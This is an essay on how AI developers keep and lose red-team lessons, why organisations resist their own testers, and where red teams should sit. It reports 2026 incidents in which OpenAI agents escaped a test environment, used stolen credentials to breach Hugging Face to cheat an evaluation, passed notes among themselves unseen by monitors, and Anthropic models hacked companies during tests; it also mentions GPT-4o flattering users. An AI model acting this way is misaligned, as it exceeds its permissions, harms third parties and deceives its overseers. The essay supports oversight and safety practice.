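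|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 42% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| 0.90 | 73% | 28% | 6.6 months |
| 0.95 | 86% | 54% | 13.5 months |
| 0.99 | 97% | 89% | 69 months |

A yard with 3 percent of its knowledge would still work at far more than 3 percent of its old speed, since it would have the same cranes and could hire skilled workers. The estimate is also open to doubt, because nobody can observe a stock of knowledge directly. Argote and colleagues inferred it from the yards' productivity, so if a yard slowed down because steel arrived late or the ship's design changed, the slowdown could show up in their estimate as forgetting. The economist Peter Thompson studied the Liberty ships again in 2007 with better data and estimated much slower forgetting.

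Nobody has measured λ for an AI company, so we can't assume that one would lose 97 percent of its red-team lessons in a year. A single value could hardly describe both an engineer's intuition and a saved test. The model is still useful for its second term. Regular use renews knowledge, so knowledge about rare events fades unless somebody arranges practice. A team that deals with jailbreaks every day will probably remember how they work. But if the same company has had only one serious finding about an agent copying itself to another computer, it would have to schedule a drill to keep that knowledge fresh.

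Coles cites research on disasters which found that the people involved usually remember what they learned, but the lesson never spreads beyond them and is lost when they leave. Suppose 30 percent of an AI company's staff leave or change jobs each year. If one person understands a fix, the chance that this person will be gone after two years is 51 percent. If four people understand it, the chance of losing all four is about 7 percent.

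This assumes that people leave independently of one another. When OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, a whole group that had worked on the same risks broke up at once. A company can reduce this risk by ensuring that at least one person in another department understands each serious fix. It should also ask for a handover before a reorganization, because people who have moved to a new team have little time to explain their old team's decisions.

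### Old faults in new models

Models lose lessons more abruptly than people do. A model keeps what it learned in training while customers use it, but its replacement may not learn the same lessons if the developer uses different data or combines and scores the examples differently.

An old protection can fail without anyone deciding to remove it. While trying to improve GPT-4o, OpenAI weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery, and the updated model flattered users.

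OpenAI had earlier results to compare with those of GPT-6.2, so it could see before release that the new models had, in some cases, become worse at resisting jailbreaks and reporting obstacles.

These cases show that safety can get worse from one version to the next, but not how often a repaired fault returns. A lower score may mean that old attacks work again, that new ones have appeared, or both. OpenAI also chose to disclose these problems, and nobody outside the company would know about a returning fault that its tests had missed.

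OpenAI kept its new tests for sycophancy, and GPT-5 scored much better than GPT-4o, so that lesson lasted through at least one change of model. The tests may not fully explain the improvement, because OpenAI also changed its training, but they gave the next team a score to track.

When a developer releases models often, small losses of fixes add up. Suppose 90 percent of fixes carry over to each new model. After six new models, only 53 percent of the original fixes would remain. If tests caught 80 percent of the missing fixes and the developer restored those before release, it would keep 98 percent each time and 89 percent after six models. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that a fix missed once never comes back. A developer could measure its own rate by rerunning the attacks from every closed finding on each new model and recording what share of the findings had returned.

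That share would also make a good public statistic. A company could report that "of 400 closed findings, 12 returned in this model, and we repaired 11 before release" without revealing how the attacks work. Outsiders could see whether the company was getting better at making repairs last, and they could ask about the finding it had not repaired before release.

### Where to keep a lesson

A developer can keep a lesson in people's memories, in documents, in a set of tests, or in the rules for releasing a model. Each preserves something different:

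| Place | What it preserves best | How the lesson is lost | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Judgment, and the reasons for odd-looking decisions | They leave, change jobs or stop working on the subject | Shared work, handovers and drills |
| Documents | The cause, the evidence and who decided what | Nobody opens them, or the product changes until they no longer apply | An owner and a review date |
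| Test suites | The exact failure and a way to check for it | The product or the attackers change, or somebody deletes a test that always passes | New variations and new attacks |
| Release rules | The duty to check before launch | Managers grant exceptions, weaken the wording or approve without looking | A record of every exception and change |

Tests are the most reliable of these for a fault that someone can reproduce, because they run whether or not anybody remembers the original finding. But they can give false confidence. The invented password agent, for example, did very well on tests that nobody had updated when it learned to fill in forms. Developers can also weaken a test by accidentally including its prompts in the training data.

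A test, like a written rule, needs a link to the finding that prompted it, or somebody may delete it to shorten the launch process. Models may pass a test only because each training team has kept the examples that go with it, but once every model has passed for two years, the test looks like a waste of computing power.

Release rules have a different weakness, because the people they restrain can often change them. Coles describes research on "organisational forgetfulness", in which small changes gradually push an old lesson aside as new issues take priority. A company might require a test before every launch, then exempt minor updates, then call most updates minor. Each step could be sensible, yet after a year the rule would rarely apply. Someone should review all the exceptions together at least once a year.

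For serious findings, a developer should use all four and connect them. The register would hold the cause and the decision. The test would be labelled with the finding's code, the release rule would require the test, and at least two people in different teams would know why it mattered. This is too much work for every successful prompt, but it is worth doing for a fault that could help someone build a weapon or empty a bank account.

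A developer can test its records by picking a closed finding at random and giving its record to an engineer who joined after the repair. Within a day, the engineer should be able to explain the fault, run the original attack and find the protection that now stops it. If the engineer has to call a former employee to do this, the record is incomplete.

A developer could test its usual checks by training a small experimental model without the examples that fixed an old fault. The red team would first confirm that the fault had come back. The developer would then run the checks on the model without telling the people who review the results what was missing. If the model passed, the checks would probably also miss the fault in a real release.

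## Why organizations resist their own red teams

When a red team finds a weakness, other people in the company get more work, and some of them may have to explain a mistake. Many of those people outrank the testers. They can resist a finding after it is reported, or prevent it by scheduling the test late, narrowing its scope or hinting at the result they want. Keeping a careful register of findings doesn't help with weaknesses that go unreported for these reasons.

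### What 17 practitioners in China described

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design may mean redoing much of the work.

Two testers described pressure to lose. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In the other case, the red team attacked a weather-forecasting system and made up disaster reports, which leaders at first thought might make good social media promotion. The team also found a way to pause the sensors connected to the system. The leaders became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was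 in the system's architecture.

Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational resistance" for cases in which a test finds a serious problem and people with power oppose or delay the change needed in response.

A second pattern, termed "organizational mediocracy", is settling for minimum compliance. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four testers each monitored their own share of a keyword list and did not discuss any wider goal. Such a team could test for months without reporting a scam email, because a good scam email contains no forbidden words. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant, because regulators would punish the worst company and customers would dislike the most cautious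 one.

The third pattern, "organizational inertia", is the hardest to notice because the tests find few faults. One researcher said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults where the developers expect them. Another tester's manager told the team to be imaginative and skip any attack already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky because old faults can return in new models.

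Red teams also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior defending engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who had to look at violent or pornographic output said their employers mostly left them to cope alone. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or quit, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered more "stable".

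Some organizations behaved better. When people testing a therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet them and arranged for a counselor to follow up. One outnumbered red team used ChatGPT to generate many pieces of misinformation from a few good ones, and eventually took over leading the exercises from the defenders.

The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it can't show how often. All the participants worked in China, where government keyword lists shape what companies test for. More than half had under a year of experience, and their average age was 26. They included university researchers, contractors and company staff, with only a few people in each kind of job. The researchers recruited through social networks and referrals from participants, which may have brought in people with similar complaints. The study doesn't include accounts from the bosses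 who hinted or the leaders who were furious.

### Why a sensible manager might leave a fault alone

People can resist a red team's findings without being careless about safety. Suppose a fault has a 10 percent chance of causing a $50 million incident in the coming year, and repairing it would cost $1 million, including the cost of delaying the launch. The company should pay for the repair, because the expected loss is $5 million.

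The product manager, by contrast, will certainly lose a $40,000 bonus if the launch is late. An incident would do perhaps $100,000 of damage to the manager's career, but it has only a 10 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $10,000. The manager therefore does better by finding reasons to doubt the red team.

In general, the company gains from a repair when *pH* > *C*, and the manager gains when *pb* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance of an incident, *H* and *C* are the company's costs from the incident and the repair, and *b* and *c* are the manager's own costs from each. To change the manager's mind in this example, the company must raise *b* above $400,000 or cut *c* below $10,000. Raising *b* means punishing people heavily for incidents, which gives them a strong reason to hide warnings. Lowering *c* is usually safer, for instance by postponing the manager's deadline when a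 serious finding arrives.

Managers also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If five independent faults each have a 10 percent chance of causing an incident in a year, a manager who leaves them alone has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of getting through the year without one, and may conclude that the red team exaggerates. A manager who repairs all five will probably also have a quiet year, but will have to explain five delays and won't be able to show in a performance review that the repairs prevented an accident.

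A finding may threaten the careers of both the person who reports it and the person who built the faulty system. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work on security teams, which found that red teamers often cause blame-shifting, distrust and lower morale when they in effect grade the defenders. One of their interviewees tested a virtual try-on app that at first fell short of Apple's App Store standards. The staff had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. It would help to judge defenders by how quickly and durably they repair faults instead of by how many attacks succeed.

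### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told The New York Times, which saw the messages, that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the Times report.

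In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, describes the purpose as cheating on an internal evaluation. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months and had also breached a second company. OpenAI said the models reached a limited amount of private data at Hugging Face and called the incident the most severe of its kind that its models had caused.

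OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and its technical report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Kai Chen of OpenAI's alignment team told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked the security controls to catch such behavior and that its models had improved faster than it expected. The second explanation is probably true, but it is also a reason to take staff warnings more seriously, because a company with unreliable forecasts depends more on what testers see.

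OpenAI disputes that it dismisses warnings. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, 杨 (2026) reports that spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once when outside researchers report a flaw. He also acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. But some outside researchers who had found bugs that exposed employees' internal messages said the company initially disregarded them.

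The emails are unusually good evidence because the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen, and they concerned monitoring, one of the things that failed. They don't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the agents. A company of OpenAI's size must also receive many warnings, and journalists look for the ones that came true. The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly inaccurate, because the executives answered but put the schedule first. Their choice is harder to fix than an unread email, because a better reporting channel would have delivered the same message to the same people.

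OpenAI responded much more forcefully after the breach, with pauses in training, new reviews and a procedure for disclosing incidents. By then the harm was public and the benefit of prevention was easy to see.

The problem extends beyond one test or one company. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, though these concerns were not about testing models. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on their public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Competition gives every developer the same reason to keep a launch date. In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic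 researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach.

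OpenAI announced that an investigation had found that the three dismissed safety team members "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published the details.

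The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about the company's models to the press and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

| Researcher | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Internal policies for the investigation were still being written at the time, and Korbak tried to follow them. |
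| Wang | OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. Wang had received that access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes. |
| Balesni | Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor, with the knowledge of board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. |

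Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that holds dangerous information must be able to dismiss people who mishandle it, and it may have good reasons to keep the evidence private. But the researchers could have broken a rule that nobody had made clear, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

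The effect on other staff does not depend entirely on who is right. The researchers fear that former colleagues will stop raising concerns or talking to outside evaluators, because conduct that seemed normal in September led to dismissal in October. They offer no measurement of this and, as interested parties, might overestimate it. Still, even if its decision was justified, OpenAI could easily grant one of their requests, which is to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Engineers would then have less reason to keep quiet about everything, because they would know exactly what is allowed.

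### A red team that won too early

The US military ran one of its largest war games, Millennium Challenge, in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in computer simulations and live exercises. US Joint Forces Command organized it to test new ideas about how to fight. The red team, led by retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile country in the Persian Gulf.

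Van Riper expected the American side, called Blue, to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. He then struck first, with a mass of missiles and small boats, and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The organizers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper later said they also told him to switch on his air-defense radars, exposing them to attack by Blue, and forbade him to fire on some of the arriving aircraft. He quit as red commander partway through and complained that the organizers had scripted the result.

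The organizers had a serious defense. They had planned an experiment of about three weeks, with thousands of real troops waiting to take part. If the fleet had stayed sunk, those troops would have had little to do, and the military would have learned nothing about the later stages. Senior officers denied that anyone had rigged the game. Van Riper was not a neutral witness, since he had criticized the command's ideas before.

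Restarting was reasonable, but the restrictions that followed are harder to defend. In its final report, quoted in Micah Zenko's 2015 account of the exercise, the command acknowledged that limits on the red force had eventually led to a scripted ending that guaranteed a Blue victory. A spokesman had said that the exercise validated the main concepts, but a game can't validate a plan that the enemy isn't allowed to defeat.

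If a red team gets past an AI developer's filter on the first morning of a two-week test, it makes sense to close that route and let the testers look for others. The developer should write down the first result before anyone restarts the test, and then record each new restriction, who imposed it and why. Otherwise, the final report may describe two weeks of successful defense and leave out the early breach.

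### What psychological safety can and cannot do

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". People on such a team expect to be able to admit a mistake, ask a naive question or disagree with the boss without being humiliated or punished. Psychological safety does not require friendliness or low standards.

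Edmondson came to the idea through a study, published in 1996, that compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the best-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had more on record. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The more open units had higher recorded error rates. Nurses in the other units probably made mistakes too but did not report them.

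A red team's manager could easily misread a drop in recorded findings. If findings fall from 60 in one quarter to 30 in the next, the model may have become safer, or the testers may have learned which findings are unwelcome. To find out which, the manager could give the same model to a second team that has no stake in the result and compare the two teams' findings.

That study covered only eight units, but later work supports the link between openness and learning. In Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and they performed better. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 136 samples, Frazier and colleagues also found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning and better performance. Most of this research is correlational, so part of the link may come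 from success making teams feel safe.

Psychological safety is also mostly a measure of what happens inside a team. A red team can be open with its manager and still fail to persuade the executive who wants to launch. The two OpenAI employees spoke up, and the executives overruled them. Psychological safety makes it more likely that somebody will give a warning, but the company still needs a way to act on it.

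### Where a red team should sit

A red team needs enough independence to report unwelcome results and enough contact with engineers to get the problems fixed, and these needs can conflict. A researcher in China described testers being drawn toward the developers' way of thinking, which is a risk of close contact. US airports offer some evidence that independence matters, since checkpoint screeners did worse when the testers came from headquarters.

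Hiring outside testers does not guarantee independence. Both people who told Ren and colleagues about pressure to let the defenders win worked for outsourcing firms. An outside firm may want another contract, and a client that can stop the test has as much power over it as a boss would. Independence depends more on who controls the testers' budget and pay, and who can end a test.

Microsoft's work on Phi-3, in which the red team's findings went straight to the training staff, also offers some evidence that contact between testers and developers helps. But no one ran the same project with a more distant red team, so it does not show how much the contact helped. A sensible arrangement would let testers work beside engineers every day, while someone with no launch date to meet sets the testers' budget, scope and pay. Engineers could explain how the model works but could not choose the attacks.

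A reporting line from the red team to the board can lead to action. OpenAI's board safety committee has asked for delays, though that is one company's experience and does not show that models became safer. A line that ends with executives is weaker because the same people may be responsible for the launch, as the emails about monitoring illustrate. The head of the red team could meet the board committee a few times a year, without other executives in the room, and bring a list of overdue severe findings. Internal auditors at many public companies already have similar access to the board's audit committee. The directors would need enough technical help to judge the list, or they would probably defer to management.

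Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development. Their interviews show why late findings meet resistance, but the study did not compare projects that tested early with projects that tested late. The reasoning is still strong. A tester who examines the design of an AI weather system before anyone builds it can suggest a different connection to the sensors without anyone having to throw away a finished product. Late tests remain necessary because the model will change. A red team that helped shape the design may also become attached to it, so the team that tests the finished product should include some newcomers.

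Aviation provides the best evidence that protecting people who report problems brings in more reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, controllers and others to report safety problems in the United States. NASA does not enforce the rules, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system has received well over a million reports. Nobody can know how many people would have reported without this protection, but pilots seem very unlikely to have volunteered so many of their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses.

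An AI developer could let staff report problems to someone who does not decide their pay or promotion, and promise not to punish honest mistakes that they report promptly. It would still have to punish people who deliberately leak dangerous information. To keep that exception from becoming a pretext for retaliation, someone outside the chain of command could review the dismissal of any employee who had recently raised a safety concern. An appeal to senior leadership, as in OpenAI's incident procedure, offers little protection when the disagreement is with senior leadership.

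The developer can check whether its staff trust the protection by accepting both named and anonymous reports and comparing how serious the two kinds are. If people sign reports of small faults but report serious ones anonymously, they are probably still afraid.
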